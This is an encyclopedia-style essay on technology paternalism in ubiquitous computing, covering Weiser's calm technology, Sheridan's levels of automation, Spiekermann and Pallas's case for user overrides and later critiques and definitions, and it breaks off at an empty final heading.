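# Technology paternalism and the loss of human control in ubiquitous computing

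## What is ubiquitous computing, and what does it do without being asked?

Ubiquitous computing, also called pervasive computing, is computing built into everyday objects and places, where it works largely unnoticed. Sensors, processors and motors sit in thermostats, cars, door locks and hospital beds, and many of these devices act on what they detect without waiting for an instruction. Much of what they do is welcome, but a car or heating system that acts by itself can also act against its user. When it does so in the name of the user's own good, critics call this technology paternalism.

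### From Weiser's laboratory to the connected home

The idea of ubiquitous computing goes back to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at PARC, Xerox's research centre in California. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) argued that the most profound technologies "are those that disappear". Weiser's model was writing, because people take in a street sign without noticing that they are reading, whereas they had to concentrate on the personal computer of 1991 itself. He proposed replacing it with hundreds of computers per room, some the size of a sticky note, some the size of a sheet of paper and a few the size of a blackboard. PARC had already built prototypes of each, along with badges that opened doors only for the right wearer and allowed telephone calls to be forwarded to wherever the wearer was in the building.

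Weiser illustrated the idea with a day in the life of a woman named Sal. Her surroundings are full of computers, but they do rather little to her that she has not asked for. Her alarm clock detects that she is tossing in bed and asks "coffee?", and she mumbles yes. The clock can process only the words "yes" and "no." When she enters her office building, the machines at her desk prepare to log her in but don't finish until she walks into the room. Most of the other devices show her information, such as who has walked past the house, where traffic is slow, and whether there is fresh coffee down the hall.

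Weiser and his PARC colleague John Seely Brown later named this ideal calm technology, meaning technology that stays at the edge of attention until somebody needs it. But people may fail to notice what a device at the edge of their attention is doing. Weiser saw part of this danger, warning in a discussion of privacy that hundreds of networked sensors in every room could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy". By 1999 he had come to think that the problem people described as privacy was "really one of control". Sarah Spiekermann, then an information-systems researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, takes this remark as a starting point in *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, which she wrote to find out how much control people want over ubiquitous computing systems.

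The European Commission long preferred to call the same programme "ambient intelligence", meaning surroundings that sense the people in them and adapt to them. It wanted the term to put human needs ahead of technical possibilities. In *Ubiquitäres Computing*, a German technology assessment, Friedewald, Raabe and colleagues (2009) regard the differences between these labels as mostly academic. One of the features they list as common to all of them is that the system recognises recurring tasks and handles them without the user stepping in.

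The smart home now sold in shops is a piecemeal version of ubiquitous computing. A household buys a thermostat, a lock, some lamps, a voice-controlled speaker and perhaps a robot vacuum cleaner, and connects them through the home network and a phone app. The devices often also depend on the manufacturer's servers, so a company the residents have never dealt with in person can change how their home works.

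### Sensing, inferring, deciding, acting

Spiekermann describes ubiquitous computing as the automation of everyday life. This description is useful because automation engineers have long divided what such systems do into steps. A heating system that learns a household's habits goes through all of them.

Thermometers measure the temperature of each room, a motion detector in the hall registers people passing, and the heating system logs every turn of the dial. After a few weeks, the software can infer from these records that on weekdays the hall falls still at about ten past eight, somebody comes home at half past five, and the living room needs forty minutes to warm from 17 to 20 degrees. It then decides to let the house cool in the morning and light the boiler at ten to five. It switches the burner and opens the valves, and the thermometers register the result, which restarts the loop of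 sensing, inference, decision and action. The computer scientist Albrecht Schmidt calls this implicit interaction, since nobody has typed in a timetable and the residents' ordinary movements serve as the input.

An old-fashioned thermostat also runs in a loop, but it holds the room at a temperature that a person has chosen. The learning system chooses the temperature itself, based on a guess about what people are doing. If a resident stays in bed with flu, the sensors correctly detect no movement in the hall, but the software wrongly infers that the house is empty and lets her bedroom cool.

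Engineers distinguish input automation, which collects and analyses information, from output automation, which decides and acts. Spiekermann borrowed the distinction from Raja Parasuraman and Thomas Sheridan, two researchers on how people work with machines, and used it to sort the projects described in *IEEE Pervasive Computing*, a leading magazine of the field. She went through twelve issues from 2003 to 2005 (her summary gives the period as 2002 to 2005) and kept only articles that described a single project in detail. That left 28 of 174 articles, covering 30 applications. Of these applications, 28 (93%) automated input and nine included some output automation, so at least seven must have done both. Only two struck her as properly proactive, in the sense that the system made a decision for the person. One was for tending vineyards, and the other supplied music during sport.

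So in those years the field was mostly building ways to observe things, and about two thirds of the applications observed other people. Spiekermann left out robots and the magazine's pages on products already for sale, so she counted what laboratories were writing about some twenty years ago. Her 93% doesn't measure how much of the equipment in a present-day home or car acts by itself. The two halves are also less separate than their labels suggest, since a motion detector installed to show whether Grandmother is up can later switch off her stove.

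### How far the machine goes

Output automation comes in degrees. Sheridan worked out a scale of ten, which the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, gives in plain words. Counted from the bottom, it runs like this:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
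| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Acts if the user approves |
| 6 | Gives the user a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if the system rates this as necessary |
| 10 | Acts autonomously, without human intervention |

The same heating system could operate at several of these levels. At level 4, it sends a message at eight in the morning suggesting 17 degrees for the day and leaves it to a resident to change the setting. At level 6, it sends a message that the temperature will drop in ten minutes unless somebody taps a button. At level 10, it cools the house without sending a message. The veto at level 6 helps the woman with flu only if she is awake. If she sleeps through the ten minutes, she will be as cold as she would be at level 10, whereas at level 4 the house would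 stay warm.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by giving each of four stages its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This describes the heating system better than a single number does, because all three versions of the system fully automate the first two stages and differ only in the last two. A designer can therefore automate the prediction of when people come home and still leave the decision with the residents.

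The right level of automation depends on how serious a mistake would be. The FAA advises designers to go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) when a task involves greater uncertainty and risk, and it accepts high automation when both are low. This advice is meant for professionals at consoles, who are trained to judge suggestions and required to stay alert. People at home have neither that training nor that duty, and they have less patience for messages. Some will gladly accept an occasional cold bedroom if they never have to think about the boiler.

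### Three senses of control

"Control" has more than one meaning in this field. To an engineer, a control system keeps some quantity at a prescribed value, so a house that stays at exactly 17 degrees all day is under control whether or not anyone in it wants that temperature. Psychologists use the word for something a person has. In 1973 the psychologist James Averill distinguished three forms of it, which Spiekermann applies to computerised surroundings. Cognitive control is knowing and understanding what happens. Decisional control is having a choice, including whether the thing happens at all. Behavioural control is being able to act on the event directly, above all to stop it.

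A person can have one of these without the others. Residents who receive a message after every temperature change, as at level 7, know what the system did but had no part in the decision. Someone who finds a cold radiator and turns up the dial can stop the cooling without knowing why it began. Missing knowledge is enough to cause trouble, as it did in a project Spiekermann recounts. A system called iCAMS automatically forwarded telephone calls to wherever it calculated that the person was best reached. Callers could not tell where a call was going, were puzzled when a colleague picked up, and felt slightly uneasy. The engineers eventually removed automation from the design.

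Psychologists also distinguish actual control from perceived control, and many think perceived control better predicts how well people function. Spiekermann's studies deal with perceived control because she wanted to know what people would buy. Actual control matters more for deciding whether a device overrules its user. A reassuring button connected to nothing would increase people's perceived control without giving them any more actual control.

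Sheridan's scale only partly measures lost control. It ranks automation by who approves an action and who is told about it, but largely leaves open whether anyone can undo it. The wording for level 10, "without human intervention", could describe a boiler that nobody needs to adjust or one that nobody can. The two boilers differ in whether they allow an override, which is a user's act that stops, reverses or replaces what the system has decided. A highly automatic heating system with a working dial may therefore leave its owner more control than a less automatic one that asks for approval and then locks the setting until evening.

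### What counts as paternalism

Philosophers argued about paternalism long before anyone accused machines of it. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as interference by a state or an individual with another person, against that person's will, on the claim that this will benefit the person or protect them from harm. A later version of the entry breaks the definition into three conditions. A doctor who hides a grave diagnosis from a patient so that she will not lose heart meets all three.

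First, the act or omission has to interfere with the other person's liberty or autonomy. The doctor's silence does that, since the patient cannot plan for an illness she has not heard of. Second, she must not have consented. If she had asked him beforehand to spare her bad news, his silence would carry out her wish. Third, he must do it only because he believes it is good for her. A doctor who keeps quiet for fear of a lawsuit may be doing something worse, but he is not being paternalistic.

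The wording of the second condition affects which cases count as paternalism. "Against their will" suggests a person who objects, while "without consent" also covers someone who never noticed. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophical paper on the concept, uses a still wider condition that includes interference merely indifferent to the person's values or preferences. A house that cools while its owner sleeps overrides no one's will, so it isn't paternalistic on the narrow wording, but it might be on the wider ones if the other conditions hold.

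Dworkin also prefers a morally neutral definition of paternalism. He would first decide whether an act is paternalistic and then argue about whether it was justified, although many people use the word as a reproach. That order seems sensible for judging machines too.

How easily paternalism can be justified depends largely on the state of mind of the person held back. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) explains that soft paternalism permits interference only when the person's choice to act was not substantially voluntary. For example, a lifeguard may pull back a tourist who is wading into a current she doesn't know about. The law article *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* defines hard paternalism roughly as limiting the liberty of someone who is acting with substantial autonomy, in conduct that concerns only that person. An example is a lifeguard dragging out a strong local swimmer who knows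 the current well and came to swim in it. The article treats soft paternalism as no longer of serious theoretical interest, and the debate is indeed mostly about the hard kind.

The argument for stopping him is that if we can keep people from harming themselves, we should. Arneson gives two liberal replies. The first is that a policy of permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, even when it turns out well. In *Paternalism*, an earlier paper with the same title as his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin found both arguments in John Stuart Mill and noticed that the first is weaker. An argument from consequences can only create a presumption against interfering, which good enough evidence of benefit could defeat. If autonomy matters in itself, better evidence about drowning does not by itself settle whether to interfere.

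Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term "libertarian paternalism" for steering people towards what is good for them while leaving every option open, as a canteen does when it puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf. It is open to dispute whether this interferes with anyone's liberty, and so whether it is paternalism on Dworkin's terms. Much depends on how hard the other options are to reach. A heating schedule that a resident can change with one turn of a dial is a mild form of steering. If the same setting is four menus deep in a phone app, the option is still open, though perhaps not to a guest or someone without a phone.

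## What does the charge of technology paternalism say?

Spiekermann and Pallas (2006), in *Technology paternalism*, thought the debate about ubiquitous computing dealt mostly with privacy and data security and neglected control. They wanted it also to address how people could keep control in surroundings "supposed to be totally automated". For example, a heating system that keeps all its temperature readings inside the house raises few privacy concerns, but it may leave someone in a cold bedroom with no way to turn up the heat.

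### What the privacy debate left out

Spiekermann was then working on RFID, the small radio tags that identify an object to a reader nearby. *Technology Paternalism* (Pallas and Spiekermann 2005), a working paper with the same abstract as the later article, still had RFID and sensor networks in its subtitle. Researchers had run focus groups about the tags for the Metro Group, a German retailer, and Spiekermann's lecture slides list five fears that emerged from those groups. Four were about what others could learn from the tags. Strangers might read out what a person is carrying, follow her by her belongings, work out whom she knows, or hold her responsible for an object traced back to her. The fifth was technology paternalism, which doesn't require an outsider to learn anything. The focus groups suggest that shoppers could distinguish being watched from being restricted, though they can't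 show how common these fears were.

Privacy and technology paternalism are still related because both concern control. In her later book, Spiekermann follows the privacy scholar Irwin Altman, who defined privacy as the selective control of access to oneself. She illustrates this with the telescreens in George Orwell's *1984*, which watch people in their own rooms. She argues that much of the horror comes from the characters being unable to change the settings or switch the screens off. On this view, privacy is control over input automation, while technology paternalism threatens control over output automation. A household can have one without the other, as with the woman in the cold bedroom, who controls who sees her data but has no say over her radiator.

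The phrase was already in use. Bjørn Hofmann wrote about "technological paternalism" in medicine in 2003, and J. M. Williams made it the title of a December 2004 piece in *Prism*, an American magazine for engineering educators. Spiekermann and Pallas, who cite Williams, gave the idea a working definition for ubiquitous computing and added a demand.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, their case runs roughly like this:

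1. Ubiquitous computing fills everyday objects with machines that act by themselves, following rules that somebody has programmed.
2. Some of these rules restrict what people do, on the ground that the restriction is good for them.
3. A programmed rule can be absolute, so that the person it restricts has no way to overrule it.
4. People need to notice a decision in order to control it, and ubiquitous computing aims to go unnoticed.
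5. Technology should restrict an act only if somebody other than the person acting bears its costs.
6. Therefore, people should in general be able to overrule a machine's decisions, and designers should consider any exception very carefully.

Premises 1 to 4 are about what machines do or could do, and premise 5 is a moral claim. The argument needs both. A safety officer could accept all the facts but reject the conclusion because she thinks preventing blindness matters more than letting people choose to risk it. An engineer might share the moral claim but doubt the facts, perhaps because every machine he has built has an off switch. The argument also allows exceptions. Premise 5 suggests that a machine may have the final say where overruling it would hurt somebody else.

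### What the definition adds to ordinary paternalism

Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, quote the full definition of technology paternalism as the "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines that cannot be overruled by object ...". Taken alone, this definition would also cover an automatic garage door that closes through a fault and won't reopen, although nobody would claim that this was for the owner's good. The idea of benefit has to come from the ordinary notion of paternalism, which Spiekermann and Pallas say they are extending. Nova (2008), in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, reproduces the passage that names their two additions, which are that machines act autonomously and that they can become "absolute" forces through their coded rules.

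When a device acts autonomously, the decision behind its action has already been made. A doctor who withholds a diagnosis makes that decision about a particular patient at the time, and the patient can later confront her. An autonomous device applies a rule that somebody set months or years earlier for users in general, so a person facing a locked door or a drill that won't start has nobody in the room to argue with. Spiekermann and Pallas stress that technology only follows the rules people put into it, and they look for the patrons (those whose rules a device carries out) among engineers, marketers and regulators.

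Absoluteness means that there may be no exceptions beyond those the programmer foresaw. A police officer can let a speeding driver go if there is a woman in labour on the back seat. A fixed speed limiter would still hold the car to the limit unless an engineer had provided for that case. Spiekermann and Pallas cite the law professor Lawrence Lessig, whose 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* is known for the idea that software can regulate behaviour as law does. Somebody can break a written law and face the penalty, but a programmed lock can make the forbidden act impossible.

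Nova considers exceptions the central problem and complains that many of the engineers he has talked to play them down. In his example, a grandmother goes to stay with her grandson on the spur of the moment, and her refrigerator stays shut for two weeks. A system that has learned her habits calls an ambulance. A neighbour would probably have telephoned first. The false alarm does not restrict her, so the case falls outside the definition, but the same fault in a device that locks doors or stops machines would restrict someone.

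Much of the case against technology paternalism depends on whether a person can stop the machine. A device can act autonomously and still let people overrule it. In a note to their article, Spiekermann and Pallas mention a driver-assistance project whose engineers demanded a system that could "perform any semi- or fully autonomous manoeuvres" but that drivers could always overrule.

The word "owners" is a problem in the definition, because construction workers don't usually own their drills and tenants don't usually own their boilers. Taken literally, the definition wouldn't cover a drill if the building firm that owns it can unlock it from the office, even if the worker holding it can do nothing. The definition works better if it depends on whether the device's user can readily overrule it, since someone with tools and enough time can overrule almost any machine.

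### A belt, a key and a drill

The rule in premise 5 resembles John Stuart Mill's principle that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. As Kinder and colleagues report it, controlling technology should limit an action only when that action harms somebody other than the person or institution taking it. Air pollution is the model case, since one factory's emissions affect the whole neighbourhood. Spiekermann and Pallas count any other use of such technology as paternalistic and want designers to avoid it. Their use of the word implies disapproval, whereas Dworkin wanted to keep it neutral. On his approach, someone could admit that the drill is paternalistic and still defend it.

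Their most familiar example is the car that beeps when the driver hasn't fastened the seat belt. As Nova summarises it, they show that this meets the criteria for ordinary paternalism, because the driver hasn't asked for the noise and it is there for his own safety. Whether it also meets their stricter definition depends on what the driver wants to overrule. He may be unable to silence the beep, but he can still drive unbelted if he can stand the noise. An interlock that kept the engine from starting until he fastened the belt would remove that choice too.

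The rule seems to forbid a seat-belt alarm that a driver alone in the car cannot silence, because he is the one who would be hurt in a crash. It does permit the alarm to put pressure on a back-seat passenger, whose unbelted body can strike the person in front. It could also permit pressure on the lone driver if the cost of his hospital care, shared among everyone who pays for health insurance, counts as a cost to others, but the rule alone doesn't settle whether it does.

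The Alcokey, a concept that the Swedish car maker Saab presented to discourage drunk driving, restricts the driver much more. The driver blows into a mouthpiece on the key fob, a sensor measures the alcohol in the breath, and the engine stays locked if the reading is too high. The rule allows the lock because a drunk driver endangers everyone else on the road. The lock also protects the driver, but the danger to others is enough to justify it. To that extent the Alcokey isn't paternalistic, even though it is strict.

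But the rule is about acts, and the Alcokey responds to measurements. If a faulty sensor reports alcohol in the breath of a sober nurse on her way to a night shift, the lock stops an act that would have harmed nobody, and her patients may suffer from her absence. A lock can therefore have a purpose that fits the rule and still violate the rule in a particular case. How often that happens depends on the sensor's error rate and on how many drivers are sober. On most morning commutes nearly all of them are, so even a small rate of false alarms could stop more sober drivers than drunk ones. This is a reason to consider an override even for devices that protect other people, though a drunk driver could misuse it.

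Spiekermann and Pallas are firmest about the drill that won't run unless its user wears safety glasses. If people drill without glasses and hurt themselves, they write, "that is their choice and they have to bear the consequences". The splinters endanger the user's own eyes, so under the rule the drill should run. The case seems clearest at home, where an adult who knows the risk wants to put up one shelf. The drill might also make mistakes. If it detected glasses by an RFID tag in the frame, it could start while the glasses were in a breast pocket and fail to start for a user wearing an untagged pair that protects just as well.

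Even at home, calling it "their choice" assumes that users understand the risk. A teenager who has never used a drill may not know how badly a splinter of masonry can injure an eye, and soft paternalism would permit stopping him long enough to tell him. A drill could do this by showing a warning and then running when he pressed the trigger again, which would leave the decision to him. Spiekermann and Pallas's objection is strongest against a drill that still won't run after its user has understood the warning.

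### Can a machine be calm and under control?

Even many override buttons would not be enough, because people have to know when to press them. Spiekermann and Pallas see a conflict between control and Weiser's ideal of calm technology. In a passage that Nova quotes, they write that "if machines are controlled, then they are not calm any more". Control requires attention and visibility, but the designers of ubiquitous computing want their systems to be invisible and to adapt seamlessly. Spiekermann and Pallas ask whether this conflict can ever be resolved and leave the question open.

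To illustrate their worry, suppose a flat contains fifty devices, far fewer than Weiser imagined for a single room, and each prompts its owner to confirm two decisions a day. Over sixteen waking hours, she will face a question roughly every ten minutes. She will probably start tapping "yes" without reading, which leaves her with little more than formal control. If the devices stop prompting her, the interruptions end, but she learns of their decisions only from the effects, and of some decisions not at all.

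As a general law, though, the conflict between calm and control is overstated. A radiator dial is visible but needs no attention until someone wants to adjust it. Weiser and Brown's ideal also allows a device to move to the centre of attention when somebody needs it. Even the alarm clock in Weiser's story of Sal asks before it makes coffee, and one question at breakfast barely disturbs anyone's calm. Control requires a way to notice that something is wrong, such as a cold room, and a way to act on it. For many household decisions, both can take little effort.

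A solution is harder to see when the effect is invisible or comes too fast. If a telephone system sends a call to the wrong desk, the person it was meant for may never find out. An automatic emergency brake stops the car before the driver can object. Spiekermann quotes the computer scientist David Tennenhouse, who calls getting people out of the loop and into supervisory roles "a necessity for systems with faster-than-human response time". She doubts that this applies to ubiquitous computing in general, since so much of it observes people, who may well want to be in the loop. Tennenhouse has a point about the brake, at least, so the driver's control has to come earlier, through a setting she can choose or a switch she can find before setting off.

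So premise 4 creates a problem for the paper's own remedy, a right to the last word. People can't overrule a decision they don't notice, so this right has to include some right to be told, and being told disturbs their calm. Most people would put up with a lamp that dims too early to avoid being interrupted, but the interruption seems worthwhile when a door locks or a medicine dispenser withholds a dose.

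### Objections from the workplace

Kinder and colleagues found the idea of technology paternalism useful but too simple for the British road-maintenance company they had studied for two years. They first ask whether the places that receive the new devices are already paternalistic. An employer may already require safety glasses and discipline anyone who takes them off. A drill that checks for glasses then enforces an existing rule, and it isn't obvious what ubiquitous computing has added.

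Spiekermann and Pallas could answer that the device changes the rule, even if the wording stays the same, because people can no longer bend it. A foreman can look away while a worker drills one hole without safety glasses, in an awkward corner where they keep fogging up. Kinder and colleagues watched a crew patch holes in the middle of a road without cones, one man working while the other looked out for cars. A machine that wouldn't start without cones would have ruled out that compromise. It might have prevented an accident, or it might have left the holes in the road for another week, but either way it would have taken a judgement away from the people on the spot.

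This answer preserves the concept but shows a limit of the remedy. An override lets a worker control the drill, but his employer can still give him a formal warning for using it. The demand that people be able to overrule devices fits best where the device is the main obstacle, as it is for the owner of a private car. In a firm with strict rules of its own, an override may change very little.

Kinder and colleagues also doubt that totally automated surroundings exist. Researchers disagree about what counts as ubiquitous computing, and the systems they build vary widely. One trial Kinder and colleagues cite used mobile phones as remote controls for appliances such as dishwashers and printers. The system collected data about what people did, but it took no action until a person started it. Kinder and colleagues conclude that Spiekermann and Pallas assume a kind of system "that in this way does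 not yet exist" and is therefore hard to assess.

Spiekermann's own later survey partly supports them. Of the applications she examined, 40% automated only the input of information and gave people no way to intervene in what the applications observed. People can evidently lack control over a system that takes no action of its own, and a definition based on autonomous action misses this.

Even so, the 2006 argument doesn't depend on total automation. The drill is barely automated. The worker chooses the spot, holds the tool and pulls the trigger, and the machine only imposes a condition for starting. The Alcokey likewise leaves all the driving to the driver. One absolute rule in an otherwise ordinary tool is enough to restrict somebody, and an engineer could write such a rule in 2006. The phrase "totally automated" made the thesis sound more dependent on a distant future than it was. The objection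 does weaken any claim about scale. Three examples show that technology paternalism is possible, but not how much of daily life it affects, and Kinder and colleagues are right to ask who exactly loses control and whether somebody else gains it.

Their most damaging criticism, made in a footnote, is that the rule about costs to others only moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to decide what the public good requires. In the drill example, a worker who loses an eye on a building site may sue his employer, and the employer's contract with a client may require every worker to follow the safety rules. The employer then loses money and perhaps the contract. Because the employer is somebody other than the person acting and bears a cost, Spiekermann and Pallas's rule would allow the lock on the drill after all. The same drill would have to run in a private garage but could lock on a building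 site, although the danger to the user's eyes is the same.

Spiekermann and Pallas could reply that a cost the law has shifted onto the employer shouldn't count, since otherwise a legislature could justify any restriction by making somebody else liable. They would then need a way to tell shifted costs from real ones, and the shared hospital bill shows how hard that is. It also isn't clear that workers would benefit if the law moved the cost back to them. A labourer under pressure to finish by four o'clock may leave his safety glasses in the van without having freely chosen to risk his sight, and having to pay compensation gives his employer a reason to ease that pressure. Kinder and colleagues describe employers as caught between acting paternalistically and being sued.

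On the question of who decides, Spiekermann and Pallas call for wide public discussion that involves the people affected. In a note, they compare their approach to the Danish consensus conferences, in which lay people prepare for a debate with experts and write down what they can agree on. This procedure gives no test for which drawbacks matter, so the result may depend on who takes part. Motorists, for example, might reach a different view of seat belts from casualty surgeons.

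The rule is of some use even before anyone has drawn the line exactly. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the lock, who has to name a person other than the user and say how the act would harm that person. Saab can easily do this for the Alcokey. A building firm can do it for the drill, if liability counts as harm. A manufacturer that wanted to put the same lock on a drill for home use would struggle to name anyone, and would have to openly defend the lock as being for the owner's own good.

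## Can a machine be paternalistic?

The charge of technology paternalism faces a problem because paternalism usually depends on a motive. On Dworkin's definition, a doctor who hides a diagnosis is paternalistic only if he does it because he thinks it will be good for the patient. A drill that won't start without safety glasses has no beliefs about what is good for its user. Either no machine can be paternalistic, or the motive has to come from somewhere other than the machine, or paternalism doesn't need a motive.

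Some writers attribute the motive to the people who designed the device. Others look only at what happens to the user, or at what the user perceives. They can all agree about a seat-belt alarm, but they disagree about devices whose effects people don't notice.

### The device as a stand-in

Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, treats a device as a stand-in for a person. In medicine, a proxy is someone, often a relative, who makes decisions for a patient unable to make them, and an ideal proxy only passes on what the patient would have wanted. Millar's main example is an implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heart and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Jane is a fictional patient whose story he adapted from first-person accounts. After she feels light-headed in a meeting and receives several shocks, each like the kick of a horse, her doctors tell her that the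 device performed perfectly.

The defibrillator will try to resuscitate Jane whenever her heart rhythm becomes dangerous, but only while it is switched on. The on/off setting therefore settles a moral question about her death, and she has no direct way to change it. The device is her proxy if the setting matches her own decision, but if somebody else chose it and she would have chosen differently, the device is that person's proxy and any paternalism is that person's too. Millar thinks it is enough for designers to treat the defibrillator as if it were a proxy, so he doesn't need to claim that it has a mind.

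Designers do sometimes have paternalistic motives. *Smart homes, private homes*, a 2017 study of researchers developing health technology for the home, quotes one who thought residents shouldn't have access to their own data, because looking at it makes "you feel like you didn't do very well". The doctor who hid the diagnosis had much the same reason. Remarks like this can't show how many products the motive has shaped.

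But the proxy account doesn't always trace paternalism to a motive. Millar himself warns engineers against "accidental paternalism", and an engineer who simply forgets to fit an off switch has no belief about what is good for the user. His example of a driverless car uses the word even more broadly. The car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls in the road, and it must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger, Steve. If the manufacturer has programmed it to protect Steve, and Steve would rather die than kill a child, the car is paternalistic in the ordinary sense, because it gives him a benefit he rejects.

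Yet Millar considers it paternalistic to leave Steve out of the decision however the car is programmed. If the engineers had programmed it to swerve, they would be sacrificing Steve for the child, which could not be described as being for Steve's own good. Millar is really concerned with who has the right to decide. He gives that right to Steve because Steve's life is directly at risk, but the child's life is directly at risk too.

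The account also requires a patron, somebody who chose the rule. If an engineer installs a seat-belt alarm only because regulations require it, the patron is the regulator. There is still a patron when a panel of experts or stakeholders chooses the rules. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* objects that robots would then still enforce what an authority had decided others ought to do for their own good. The patron is harder to identify when software has learned the rule. If a heating system starts to let a house cool at ten past eight because movement in the hall usually stops then, nobody has chosen that time.

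### Paternalism without a father

Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, observes that algorithmic paternalism seems to have no *pater*, the Latin for father, but he doesn't think this makes the concept useless. A system that reduces people's control over their decisions may be paternalistic even if nobody intended it, and he cites the view that technological paternalism has structural sources and doesn't depend on intentions. This view is appealing from the user's side, because the woman with flu is just as cold whether an engineer chose 17 degrees or the software calculated it, and in both cases she needs a dial to change it.

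A definition based on effect alone is too broad, however. A lift stuck between floors restricts its passengers more than any seat-belt alarm does, but nobody would call the fault paternalistic. Such a definition also fails to distinguish a lock that protects the user from one that protects the manufacturer's sales. Hofmann himself asks how anyone can know that a system restricts people in their own interest and not in its developers'.

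A definition by the philosopher Michael Kühler, which Hofmann quotes, avoids this problem. Kühler calls health apps paternalistic when they interfere with users' liberty or influence their autonomy, without the users' consent on that occasion, because their programming has the goal of promoting health. An auditor could look for such a goal in the software, but not for a belief in a thermostat. The heating engineers chose whether the system should minimise gas use or hours of discomfort, even though they didn't choose ten past eight.

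So even when software has learned a rule, whoever set its goal may be a patron. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and left out quality of life. A patient who would give up some months to avoid a harsh treatment would find her preferred option lower on the list because of a value someone else had chosen. Her doctor could still offer it, so the ranking influenced the choice but did not determine it. The forgotten off switch reflects no such goal, so it seems better to call it bad design.

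### When the user is the judge

In *Technology paternalism* (2024), which shares its main title with Spiekermann and Pallas's article, Rochi, Rauschnabel and colleagues set aside the question of who the patrons are. They wanted a questionnaire scale to help explain why people resist smart products, so they needed a definition that users could apply. They count a technology's action as paternalistic if it is autonomous and affects the user directly, somebody claims it is in her interest, she perceives it as limiting her freedom, and she can't overrule it without losing functionality.

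The claimed benefit is essential to this definition. Rochi and colleagues write that without it, users may see the loss of freedom as one of many "simple autonomy cuts". But a manufacturer can claim a benefit it doesn't intend. Suppose a printer rejects a cheap ink cartridge and displays a message that this protects print quality, when the manufacturer only wants to sell more ink. The owner feels restricted, has no way round it and has been told it is for her benefit, so the printer could meet the definition. On Dworkin's definition it isn't paternalistic, because the manufacturer isn't acting for her good. The claim may matter more for predicting whether she buys the brand again, but the motive matters more for judging the manufacturer, whose false claim makes its conduct worse.

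The condition about overruling covers more cases than it seems to. One of the people Rochi and colleagues interviewed felt disregarded because his device made backups he hadn't asked for. He could have disabled them, but his data would have been less secure, and Rochi and colleagues accept this as an example of technology paternalism. By that standard, no off switch for a useful protection would be enough, because using it always means losing the protection. The condition makes better sense if it refers to losing something other than the protection itself, as when a driver can silence the belt alarm only by disabling every other warning in the car.

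Perception also varies from person to person. If one driver welcomes the alarm and another resents it, only the second experiences technology paternalism on this definition, although their cars are identical. That result is acceptable in a survey of attitudes, but a regulator deciding whether to permit the alarm would need a definition that classifies both cars the same way.

### Five devices

The table below tests five devices against these conditions, along with Dworkin's requirement that the person hasn't consented.

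| Case | Acts unasked? | For the user's own good? | Without consent? | Does the user feel limited? | No override without loss? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt chime | Yes | Mainly | Usually | Yes | Yes | Mild paternalism |
| Oven door locked during cleaning | No, the user starts the cleaning | Partly | No, if she knows about the lock | Only if she wants to open it | Yes, until the oven cools | Agreed safety measure |
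| Alcohol interlock ordered by a court | Yes | Only secondarily | Usually | Yes | Yes | Protection of others |
| Thermostat turned down to protect the grid | Yes | Only as one of many | Depends on the contract | If the room gets cold enough | Depends on the contract | Sharing a scarce supply |
| Recommender that silently narrows choices | Yes | Unclear | Usually | No | Yes, if there is no other way to search | Depends on the reason |

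A self-cleaning oven, like the Alcokey, is restrictive without being paternalistic, though for a different reason. It burns off grease at several hundred degrees, and its door stays locked until the inside has cooled. This restricts the user more completely than a belt chime does, but she started the cleaning and, if she had read the manual, accepted the lock along with it. Rochi and colleagues wouldn't call the oven paternalistic either, because on their account a device that only performs what the user has started can't be. A user who didn't know about the lock and wants to take out a baking tray has a stronger complaint. Soft paternalism would still justify keeping the door shut for the moment, since she probably doesn't know how hot the tray is.

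Like the Alcokey, the court-ordered interlock is mainly meant to protect other people on the road. Turning down a resident's thermostat to protect the grid is easier to mistake for paternalism, because she also benefits from avoiding a power cut. But she benefits as one of thousands of customers, and her own heater barely affects whether the power fails. The electricity company turns hers down so that many small reductions add up. If the company told her it was helping her save money, she might well find the measure patronising, although the reason for it would be the same.

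Institutions can also use the language of care to serve their own interests. *Lost in translation*, a 2022 article on AI-based assisted-living technology, warns that standards of "appropriate" behaviour may look objective when they were designed to reduce staffing and save money. If cost is the real reason, the operator is controlling the resident for its own gain, as the printer manufacturer does, and calling this paternalism wrongly implies that the control is meant for the resident's good.

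The recommender is the least clear of the five. A film service that leaves out titles to save a customer time scrolling is acting for her good, at least in a small way. If it leaves out titles because they earn it less, it is exercising commercial control, but she sees the same screen in both cases. Whether this is a nudge also depends on the service's reason. *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents* points out that the definition of a nudge refers to people's best interests, which excludes malicious manipulation.

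Manipulation, by contrast, is usually defined by its method. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes the standard scheme in bioethics, in which persuasion gives reasons, coercion removes the choice, and manipulation covers everything in between. The article argues that the middle category is too broad and proposes narrower definitions. On the standard scheme, a well-meant ranking that nobody explains would be both a nudge and a manipulation. Good intentions therefore don't settle whether the service treats its customer fairly, since she can also object to how it steers her.

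### The kind nobody notices

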